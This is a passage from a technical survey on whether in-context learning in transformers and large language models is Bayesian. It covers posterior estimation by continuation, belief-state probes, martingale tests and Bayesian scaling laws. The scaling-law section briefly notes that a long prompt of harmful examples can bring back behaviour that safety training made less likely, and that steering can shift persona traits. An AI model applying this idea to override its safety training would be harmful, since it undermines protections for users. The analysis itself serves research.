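Aswadi and colleagues give an example from regression in two dimensions. The prompt contains a single input, $(1,1)$, with output 1. If we ignore the noise, this implies only that $w$ lies on the line $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior spreads smoothly along that line around $(0.5,0.5)$. A spike-and-slab prior, which gives each component a substantial chance of being close to zero, puts most of the posterior near $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but the posterior mean is again $(0.5,0.5)$.

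For the new input $(1,-1)$, the output is the difference between the two components. The Gaussian prior gives a forecast with one peak at 0, and the spike-and-slab prior gives one with peaks near 1 and −1. Both forecasts have a mean of 0. A model trained under squared error outputs only the mean, so its answer is compatible with either posterior.

Other prompts can separate the two priors. If the input is $(2,1)$ and the output is 1, the posterior mean of the weights is $(0.4,0.2)$ under the Gaussian prior. It is about $(0.21,0.58)$ under a prior where exactly one weight is nonzero and has a standard Gaussian distribution. A match with the posterior mean across many different prompts is therefore evidence about the prior.

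For a single prompt, different posteriors can give the same full forecast distribution. Suppose one observer is certain that a coin is fair, and another thinks its probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. Both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads, but the first gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.25 and the second gives it 0.34. They differ because, after one head, the second observer raises the forecast for another head to 0.68, while the first keeps it at 0.5. A model's forecasts for longer continuations therefore contain information about its posterior that its forecast for the next outcome lacks.

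### Reading a posterior from continuations

Aswadi and colleagues use this information to estimate a model's implied posterior. Their method, predictive Monte Carlo, comes from the statisticians Sandra Fortini and Sonia Petrone and has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt and get its forecast for the next observation.
2. Draw an observation at random from that forecast and add it to the prompt.
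3. Repeat this until the sequence is long, then fit the task to the whole sequence. For a coin, the fit is the share of heads. For regression, it is the least-squares estimate of $w$.
4. Return to the original prompt and repeat the procedure many times. The distribution of the fits is the implied posterior.

Sampling from an empty prompt gives the implied prior. In regression, the model predicts only outputs, so a program draws each new input from the usual Gaussian.

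The exact forecaster for the two coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8 shows why this works. After one head, its posterior probability for a bias of 0.8 is 0.8. Each simulated toss then changes the next forecast, so each continuation drifts by chance towards one bias or the other. The share of heads settles at 0.8 in 80% of continuations and at 0.2 in the other 20%. The distribution of long-run shares therefore reproduces the posterior, although no single forecast contains it.

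The researchers tried this on a small transformer trained on coins with every bias equally likely. For a prompt with 5 heads in 32 tosses, the exact posterior has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The fits from 1,000 continuations of 450 tosses each closely matched this posterior, and fits from an empty prompt approximately matched the uniform prior. Stopping after 450 tosses adds a random error of only about 0.02 to each fit.

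The method depends on exchangeability. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its observations never changes its probability. De Finetti's theorem states that any infinite exchangeable sequence is equivalent to one produced by drawing a hidden distribution at random and then drawing every observation independently from it. So if the sequences a model generates are exchangeable, they have a well-defined latent task behind them, and the long-run fits are draws from the posterior over that task. For Markov chains, where order matters, a related theorem requires only that sequences with the same starting state and the same transition counts have the same probability.

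A trained transformer may not satisfy these conditions. Suppose a model's forecasts depended only on the last ten tosses and always gave both outcomes some chance. Its next forecast would vary with the prompt, but the share of heads would approach the same value in every continuation, so the method would return the same "posterior" for every prompt.

Conditions weaker than exchangeability are also sufficient. One is that the current forecast equals the average of the possible next forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. In the two-coin example, the forecast after one head is 0.68. It becomes 0.765 after another head and 0.5 after a tail, and $0.68\times0.765+0.32\times0.5=0.68$. Aswadi and colleagues did not verify any of these conditions for their models, and they know of no practical test.

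### Implied posteriors for regression

The researchers trained two-layer transformers with about 3.5 million weights on eight-dimensional regression, using lists of 1 to 65,536 tasks. The training sequences had 64 examples, with the usual noise variance of 0.25. Each model predicted a probability for each of 256 intervals, because the method draws from a distribution.

With eight tasks on the list, the implied prior matched the list rather than the Gaussian. When a prompt contained eight examples of a listed task, the implied posterior also closely matched that of the memorizing predictor. But the listed vectors are typically about 4 units apart, so eight examples leave almost all the probability on one of them. The posterior match therefore shows mainly that the model identifies the task, and is a weak test of how it handles uncertainty.

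The task-diversity threshold and transient generalization also appeared in the implied posteriors. As the list of tasks grew, the posterior moved from the memorizing predictor's towards the generalizing predictor's. With 32 tasks, it approached the generalizing posterior during training and later turned towards the memorizing one. In a similar experiment with urns of coloured balls, the threshold was visible in the posteriors but not in the next-token forecasts when the prompt contained 16 draws.

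On prompts from new tasks, however, the implied posterior of the regression model trained on eight tasks matched neither predictor. Aswadi and colleagues leave open whether the model really departs from both posteriors on such prompts or its continuations violate the conditions of the method, in which case the fits are not draws from any posterior.

Either is plausible, because training barely constrains the model's forecasts on such rare prompts. The method then adds observations drawn from those forecasts to the prompt, which can compound any inconsistency. Reordering the examples in the prompt would be a partial check. A large change in the forecasts would show that the model's sequences are not exchangeable, but the continuations could still fail in other ways even if the forecasts changed little.

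Even a perfect match would show only how the model behaves, because the method uses only its predictions. Other researchers have looked for the posterior in the model's intermediate vectors.

### Belief states in the intermediate vectors

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this for hidden Markov models. The belief state is the posterior over the current hidden state given the tokens so far. The researchers used linear probes, which are linear regressions that predict a quantity from a network's intermediate vectors.

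Their main example has three hidden states, so a belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to one. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. The researchers trained a transformer on next-token prediction alone. A probe on its final 64-number vectors reproduced the fractal in detail.

The match improved during training and held on data not used to fit the probe. When the researchers randomly reassigned the belief states to different inputs, the fractal disappeared and the probe placed every input near the centre of the triangle. The fractal therefore did not result merely from fitting a probe to high-dimensional data.

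In this process, however, the belief state and the next-token forecast determine each other, as with the two-value coin, so the result shows little more than that the model forecasts accurately. Shai and colleagues therefore used another process, which repeats a pattern of two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows the position in the pattern gives the second bit a 50% chance of being 1 whether the first was 0 or 1, but has to remember the first bit to predict the third.

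This process has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token forecasts. A probe could recover them from the vectors of all layers together, though not from the final layer alone. The researchers compared the distances between the recovered states with the distances between the exact belief states and between the exact forecasts. The $R^2$ was 0.95 for the belief states and 0.31 for the forecasts. The transformer's vectors therefore contain information about the hidden state that is not needed to predict the next token.

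All of this evidence is correlational. The tokens determine the exact belief state, so a probe may be able to recover the belief from a vector that contains enough information about the tokens, even if the network never uses that belief. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) treats probes as one kind of evidence and adds a causal test. It also compares trained networks with untrained ones, which shows how much of a probe's success comes from the architecture.

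*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examined how a transformer computes the fractal in the three-state process. After attention but before the feed-forward network, the vectors formed a clearly different fractal, and the belief states appeared only in the final layer. Attention adds up contributions from past tokens, with weights that decay with distance, instead of updating a belief one token at a time. In this network, the exact posterior therefore appears at the end of the computation, where it is equivalent to the forecast.

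### Replacing one belief with another

Researchers can show that a network uses a belief state by replacing that state and checking the forecast. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) does this in a transformer trained on interacting agents. The researchers located the part of the vectors that encodes the belief about one agent and replaced it with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. The new forecasts matched the Bayesian forecasts for the inserted belief almost as well as the unaltered model's forecasts matched the Bayesian forecasts for its actual sequence. The researchers also mixed the original and inserted beliefs in different proportions. They conclude that the network has learned how forecasts depend on beliefs and has not just memorized the answers.

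Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, applied similar tests to six open language models, using sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had received no special training on these processes, and probes recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the beliefs at the last ten positions, the forecasts moved towards those implied by the inserted beliefs. Inserting random beliefs had no such effect. The replacement worked best in the final third of the layers.

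They point out a problem with this evidence. The next-token forecast is a linear function of the belief state, so replacing the belief also replaces any copy of the forecast that the vector contains.

The process with the third bit allows a better test. Changing the belief about the first bit should leave the forecast for the second at 50% and reverse the forecast for the third. But a transformer might attend directly to the first bit again instead of passing this information on, and then changing the belief would have no effect. A recurrent network can't look back at the first bit, so it has to carry everything it needs in its memory.

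Balcells and colleagues altered beliefs in directions that preserve the next forecast, and they could still decode the changes from later layers. They could not establish whether these changes influence forecasts beyond the current position. Their interventions therefore show that the models use something in the part of the vector that encodes the belief, but not whether it is the full posterior or only the forecast.

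### Task vectors for Markov chains

In the Markov-chain experiments of Gibson and colleagues, the unknown is again a fixed task, the chain that produced the sequence. In a memorizing model, the second attention layer passes pooled information to the final feed-forward network. The researchers call this information the "task vector". They intervened on it and measured what it contains.

| Kind of evidence | What the researchers did | Result |
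|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Replaced the task vector of one sequence with that of another | The forecast followed the posterior of the other sequence, applied to the current state of the original one |
| Intervention | Supplied the true chain's identity to the feed-forward network during training | The boundary of about 94 chains, below which models go straight to memorizing, rose about tenfold |
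| Correlation | Plotted task vectors at different stages of training | Vectors from the same chain gradually formed separate clusters |
| Correlation | Estimated how much information the vector contains about the chain | It rose towards the maximum, $\log_2 K$ bits for $K$ chains |
| Correlation | Trained linear decoders to recover the chain or the transition statistics | The vector resembled a code for the posterior more than a code for the statistics |

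The replacement experiment shows that the task vector determines which chain the model uses for its forecast. It does not show that the vector encodes a posterior, because the vector could instead contain statistics from which the feed-forward network computes the posterior. For example, in the list-based design for regression described earlier, attention delivers only the averages $b$ and $C$, and the posterior appears in a later layer. Replacing those averages would change the forecast in the same way.

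The decoding experiment addresses this, but the two possibilities are hard to separate. If $N_{ab}$ is the number of steps from state $a$ to state $b$ and $Q^{(k)}_{ab}$ is the probability of that step in chain $k$, then, apart from the first state,

$$\log P(\text{sequence}\mid k)=\sum_{a,b}N_{ab}\log Q^{(k)}_{ab}.$$

Because the log-likelihoods are linear in the counts, a linear decoder followed by a softmax could compute the posterior exactly from a vector containing only counts.

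Gibson and colleagues compared the decoders with simple networks whose vectors they had optimized either to identify the chain or to preserve the transition statistics. When the list was short enough for the size of the vector, the transformer's vector identified the chain better than one optimized for the statistics. It never preserved the statistics better than one optimized to identify the chain. This is good evidence that a posterior can be decoded from the vector when the list is short. The replacement experiment shows that the model uses the vector, but no experiment changed the posterior while leaving everything else in the vector the same.

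Models that generalize use a different circuit, called an induction head. The first attention layer adds a record of the previous state to each state. The second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states that came next. This average is close to the generalizing predictor's forecast. The circuit estimates only the transitions from the current state and does not need a posterior over whole chains. A network can therefore make nearly Bayesian forecasts without the kind of task vector that memorizing models use.

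### Forcing the model to estimate the task

If ordinary transformers do not infer the task, making them infer it might improve their predictions, especially on unfamiliar data. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* by comparing two architectures of the same size. In a standard transformer, the new input can attend directly to the examples. In the modified version, one transformer first compresses the examples into a short vector, and a second network predicts the output from that vector and the new input. For linear regression, an estimate of $w$ is the natural thing for the vector to contain.

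The researchers compared the models on regression, classification, visual puzzles and a data set of gene experiments, among other tasks. On familiar data, all models did well, and the standard transformer was usually slightly better. The researchers then tested regression and classification on inputs three times as spread out as in training. In regression, every model did much worse, though the standard transformer declined slightly less. In classification, and on puzzles with new combinations of familiar elements, all models still did fairly well, and the architectures differed little.

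In most tasks, a linear probe could recover the true task from the bottleneck, although the researchers had trained the model only to predict. Adding a training objective that rewarded a correct estimate of the task made almost no difference. But when they replaced the second network with the correct formula, such as the dot product of the estimated $w$ and the new input, errors on the more spread-out inputs fell sharply. Mittal and colleagues conclude that the modified model learns the task but not how to use it properly. Nonlinear regression was an exception, probably because the weights of a hidden neural network are too hard to infer from examples.

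In linear regression, once $w$ is known, its dot product with the input gives the right prediction for inputs of any size. But a trained network only has to approximate that product over the range of inputs it has seen. If the approximation fails outside that range, the network's predictions there will be wrong even if its estimate of $w$ is correct.

These experiments test an estimate of the task rather than a full posterior, since linear regression under squared error requires only the posterior mean of $w$. The lack of improvement is evidence that an explicit estimate has little practical value in these architectures, but it does not show whether standard transformers contain a posterior.

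Mittal and colleagues also searched both architectures for a part of the vectors that they could alter to produce the right forecast for a different task. They found one in the bottleneck model but not in the standard transformer. The search could have missed such a part in the standard transformer, because the estimate could be spread over many layers and positions. The later work on Markov chains found one in a standard transformer, though that network had only two layers and had memorized a list of tasks.

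A standard transformer may also use several mechanisms for one inference problem. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained transformers on prompts that switch between several time series. Each series has a label and evolves according to a hidden matrix. When a series resumes, the model needs the label to predict the first observation. It can predict the second without the label, by comparing the first observation with the series it has already seen.

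A Bayesian observer would combine the label and the observation in a single posterior over which series has resumed. The transformer instead used separate circuits for the two forecasts. The circuit for the second forecast made little use of the label and developed earlier in training. Daniels and colleagues call its predictions "Bayesian-style", but a single internal posterior would not explain why the two forecasts use different evidence.

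## Whether the Bayesian account holds for large language models

Nobody can compute the exact posterior predictive for ordinary text, so researchers can only test whether large language models behave in ways that Bayesian inference implies. Some check for a property that Bayesian forecasts should have under any prior. Others put simple data in the prompt, such as coin tosses, with enough tosses that the prior hardly matters. Still others derive the shape of a learning curve from Bayes's rule and fit its unknown constants to the model's behaviour.

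### The martingale test

The martingale property requires the current forecast to equal the average of the possible next forecasts. A toss that the model simulates and adds to its own prompt contains no new information about the coin, so it should not change the forecast on average. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.30. If the forecast rose to 0.36 after a simulated head and stayed at 0.30 after a tail, the average would be $0.3\times0.36+0.7\times0.30=0.318$, which violates the property.

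Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use this property as a test because it follows from exchangeability. Let $D$ be the data so far and $z_1,z_2$ the next two observations. Then

$$P(z_2=a\mid D)=\sum_u P(z_1=u,z_2=a\mid D)=\sum_u P(z_1=a,z_2=u\mid D)=P(z_1=a\mid D).$$

The first sum averages over the simulated observation $u$. The second swaps the two observations, which exchangeability allows. The same argument works for any later observation. If examples are independent given the latent task, the Bayesian predictor is exchangeable under every prior, so the test does not require knowing the model's prior.

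Passing the test is only weak evidence that a model is Bayesian. A model that always forecasts a 0.3 chance of heads passes, although it learns nothing from the tosses. A model that moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards 1 after each head and towards 0 after each tail also passes, although its forecasts depend on the order of the tosses. Falck and colleagues therefore also check whether uncertainty shrinks as the prompt grows. They measure uncertainty by the spread of fits to simulated continuations, as in predictive Monte Carlo.

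The tests covered Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. For each model, they measured whether the average outcome changed along the continuation and whether later changes were correlated with earlier outcomes, then compared the results with the 95% range for an exact Bayesian forecaster.

| Data in the prompt | Examples | Simulated observations | Result |
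|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 | 25 | Few violations, mainly by GPT-4 |
| The same coins | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Gaussian numbers with mean −1 and variance 1 | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by all models tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Invented patients, with a symptom and a disease described in words | 80 | 40 | Violations by both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

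The exact forecaster's prior hardly mattered. In one coin setting, replacing the uniform prior with one that strongly favours tails moved the range by only about 0.0001. In the test of uncertainty, the spread for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than Bayes's rule implies, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the implied rate. Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian.

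The violations in long continuations are the weakest part of this evidence. If a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, it does so in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. Falck and colleagues make this point and rely mainly on shorter continuations. The violations with Gaussian numbers and invented patients are therefore more informative.

### What a violation rules out

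The test applies only to forecasters that treat the examples as exchangeable. If the order of the data matters, a correct forecast can drift. In the earlier process with hidden states A and B, the exact Bayesian forecast after one red symbol gives red a probability of 0.644 at the next step but 0.615 at the step after that, because the hidden state may change.

Order matters in most text, and Xie and colleagues' theory models documents with changing hidden states. A language model could therefore fail the test because its prior includes sequences in which order matters. This explanation becomes less plausible with longer prompts, because a Bayesian forecaster that gave independent tosses a reasonable prior probability should learn from 50 or 100 tosses that order is irrelevant.

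For some uses, drift is an error whatever its cause. Falck and colleagues imagine a company halfway through a clinical trial that uses a language model to simulate the remaining patients. If the forecasts drift, the simulation adds evidence that isn't in the data. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024) also rely on simulated continuations in *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, but to judge whether a model suits a particular task. They assume that the model is at least approximately exchangeable, so large violations would make their method less reliable.

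### Bayesian on average over orderings

The main reply accepts that the exact property fails and asks how much the failure costs. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, consider a model that gives different forecasts when the same examples appear in a different order. Let $b$ be the Bayesian forecast, $q_g$ the model's forecast for order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of its forecasts over orders. Then

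$$\mathbb E_g\big[\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge0 .$$

The left side is the expected extra log loss from using one random order. The term $J$ is the part of that loss that averaging the forecasts over orders would remove. Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.7 and the model gives 0.6 for one order and 0.8 for the other. The average forecast is then 0.7, which is correct, but using a single order adds 0.036 bits of log loss on average.

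Chlon and colleagues measured this loss in two versions of the language model Qwen2.5. After 256 coin tosses, forecasts from the model with 7 billion weights lost 0.020 bits more than the Bayesian forecast, and those from the model with 14 billion lost 0.011 bits more. Both figures include a correction that mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into each forecast. By comparison, an exact Bayesian forecaster at this point loses only about $1/(2\times256\ln2)\approx0.003$ bits from not knowing the coin's bias.

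When the researchers averaged the smaller model's forecasts over orders, the result diverged from the Bayesian forecast by only 0.002 bits. They measured this divergence in the opposite direction, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they suggest that most of the error at this length comes from the order of the tosses.

After 256 tosses, the Bayesian forecast nearly equals the observed share of heads, so close agreement mainly shows that the model counts well. Short prompts are a better test. With four examples drawn from four possible symbols, the smaller model's averaged forecast diverged from the Bayesian one by 0.116 bits. It was much closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the observed frequencies, but those frequencies give unseen symbols a probability of zero, so any forecaster that reserves some probability for them could match the Bayesian forecast better than the frequencies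 do.

Linear regression allows a more informative comparison. The researchers wrote pairs of numbers as text and recorded the model's forecast of the next digit. Least squares and Bayesian regression predict nearly the same mean, but the Bayesian forecast is wider because the slope is uncertain. With four examples, the smaller model's forecast was closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the least-squares one in 95% of prompts, but it still diverged from the Bayesian forecast by 0.77 bits. With 100 examples, the divergence fell to 0.13 bits.

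This reply uses a different standard from the martingale test, so it does not contradict the test's results. Log loss measures forecasts on data from a real source, where new observations can correct earlier errors. In the martingale test, the model's own forecasts supply the new data, so errors can accumulate. A small loss on real data therefore does not guarantee that simulated patients are reliable. Most users also give a model the examples in only one order, so they don't get the benefit of averaging over orders.

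### Tests on newer models

The closest repeat of the martingale test on newer models is *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answered each multiple-choice question many times in a row, with earlier answers left in the prompt. For Llama, the average forecast drifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting with a few independently sampled answers in the prompt reduced the drift, and so did fine-tuning the model to match its own later forecasts.

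Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. The forecast can also settle on something worse than the model's original answer. On common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when the researchers used its average over a long series of answers, without added samples.

Results on coin tosses are mixed. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) finds that language models broadly follow Bayes's rule and attributes most deviations to poor priors. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion weights, giving them 100 tosses one message at a time. Smaller models often kept their forecasts too close to 0.5. Larger ones distinguished the coins better but often moved their forecasts too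 far towards 0 or 1. A poor prior should matter less with every toss, so it probably doesn't explain overshooting late in a sequence.

Samanta and colleagues also gave the models film ratings from a viewer of one of four types and asked them to predict that viewer's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. Mittal and colleagues found a similar gap in small networks between estimating a task and using the estimate.

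In a related test of written reasoning, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used another language model to rate how strongly six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, favoured a claim at successive stages. Under Bayes's rule, a model's initial belief should not predict the direction in which that belief changes. In 51 of 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning, models that started with a higher belief tended to raise it more. If the slope relating the change to the initial belief is 0.1, for example, a belief that starts at 0.8 changes by 0.03 more per step than one that starts at 0.5.

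Random errors in rating the initial belief would push this slope down, so they cannot explain the positive results. But the test measures how models respond to their own arguments, not how they learn from examples.

### Bayesian scaling laws

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a formula for how quickly a model adapts to a task. Suppose every example in the prompt is typical of one task. Let $P_+$ be the probability of such an example under that task and $P_-$ its probability under the alternatives, with prior probabilities $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$. After $n$ examples, the probability of another is

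$$p_n=\frac{\rho_+P_+^{Kn+1}+\rho_-P_-^{Kn+1}}{\rho_+P_+^{Kn}+\rho_-P_-^{Kn}} .$$

The constant $K$ adjusts for how much evidence the model takes from each example. With $K=1$, the formula is the posterior predictive for a finite list of hypotheses, with all the examples treated as identical.

With $P_+=0.9$, $P_-=0.3$ and a prior probability of 0.01 for the task, each example triples the task's odds, so $p_n$ rises from 0.31 with no examples to 0.57 after four and 0.89 after eight. Reducing the prior probability to 0.001 delays this rise by only about two examples. If safety training lowers the prior probability of harmful behaviour but leaves $P_+$ unchanged, a long prompt of harmful examples can bring the behaviour back.

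Arora and colleagues first tested the Bayesian formula on small transformers trained on the artificial documents of Xie and colleagues. They fitted it to the first 5% of each learning curve and used it to predict the rest. Its relative error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a power law, the best of three alternatives. The fitted prior was roughly uniform across the five sources of documents, as it was in the training data. When they fitted the formulas to the whole curve, the Bayesian formula fitted slightly worse than the others.

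For seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the four formulas had average errors of 0.160 to 0.168. The Bayesian formula's average error was 0.163, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore describe their results as compatible with Bayesian learning but not as proof of it.

The formula's parameters can still be useful. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had a lower fitted prior for unsafe behaviour than the base version, but its posterior still approached 1 after enough examples. This interpretation assumes that the formula correctly separates the prior from the other parameters. Only the artificial data, where the prior is known, allowed a direct check of this assumption.

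### A belief model of prompting and steering

A second formula makes a more specific prediction by combining examples with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its intermediate vectors. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that examples provide evidence for a concept, such as a personality trait, while steering changes the concept's prior probability. With $N$ examples and steering strength $m$, the log odds of the concept are

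$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=am+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The constant $b$ is the log of the original prior odds, $a$ measures the effect of steering, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ determine how evidence accumulates. The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log odds reach zero. For instance, if $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the log odds reach zero after 36 examples without steering. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces the number to 16, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64.

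The researchers tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers from a persona. The five personas included a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. For the number of examples at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not, the correlation was 0.97. The fit also supports the prediction, which could easily have failed, that the effects of examples and steering add up in the log odds.

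The evidence for Bayesian inference itself is weaker. If the examples are independent, Bayes's rule makes the log odds grow in proportion to $N$, so $\alpha$ should be zero. Bigelow and colleagues include $\alpha$ because evidence accumulates more slowly than this in real language models. The equation is also an ordinary logistic curve with four free constants, and researchers could use it without interpreting $b$ as a prior.

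Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, so it may not describe the response to an individual prompt. The formula covers only concepts with two alternatives. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

### How both kinds of result can be true

A forecaster can fail the martingale test and still fit the belief model. Suppose the forecaster for coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8 gives each toss half its proper weight, so a head doubles the odds of 0.8 instead of quadrupling them. At odds of 4 to 1, it forecasts heads with probability 0.68. A simulated head raises the forecast to 0.733 and a simulated tail lowers it to 0.600, so the average is

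$$0.68\times0.733+0.32\times0.600\approx0.691 .$$

The forecast drifts upward, which violates the martingale property. But if the prompt contains only heads, the log odds rise by the same amount with each toss, so the belief model fits perfectly with a smaller $\gamma$.

The martingale test is a test for exact consistency, so a large enough sample can reveal even a small drift. The fitted curves describe average behaviour, and fitting their free constants can mask a systematic error. For the models tested, the evidence is against exact, exchangeable Bayesian prediction. It supports Bayes's rule as an approximate description of how average behaviour changes with more examples, but on natural tasks the Bayesian curve has not clearly outperformed the alternatives.

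### Which small-scale findings carry over

| Finding in small transformers | Evidence in large language models |
|---|---|
| Forecasts close to the exact posterior predictive | Partial: close after many coin tosses in some models, less close for regression and short prompts |
| Sufficient statistics in the intermediate vectors | Counts can be decoded, and changing them affects the forecast |
| Belief states for hidden Markov models | Decodable, but their full causal role is uncertain |
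| Task-diversity threshold | None |
| Switch from the generalizing to the memorizing predictor | None |

To test whether Qwen2.5-7B uses counts, Chlon and colleagues copied a small part of its intermediate vectors from one sequence of coin tosses to another with different counts. This reproduced 85% to 88% of the difference between the two forecasts, while copying random parts had almost no effect. The model therefore uses information about the counts, although counts are not themselves a posterior. The evidence on belief states comes from experiments by Balcells and colleagues on six open models.

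The task-diversity threshold has no counterpart in language models because nobody has counted the tasks in ordinary text. It isn't clear what to count, since translation into French could be one task or thousands. Nobody can compute the memorizing or the generalizing predictor for text either, so researchers cannot tell whether a language model has moved from one to the other during training.

Researchers could partly test this by adding artificial tasks, such as regression problems written as text, to a language model's pretraining data. They could vary the number of distinct tasks while keeping the amount of added text the same, then test the model on new tasks at different stages of training. This could reveal a threshold or a switch for the added tasks, though not for the natural tasks in the rest of the text.
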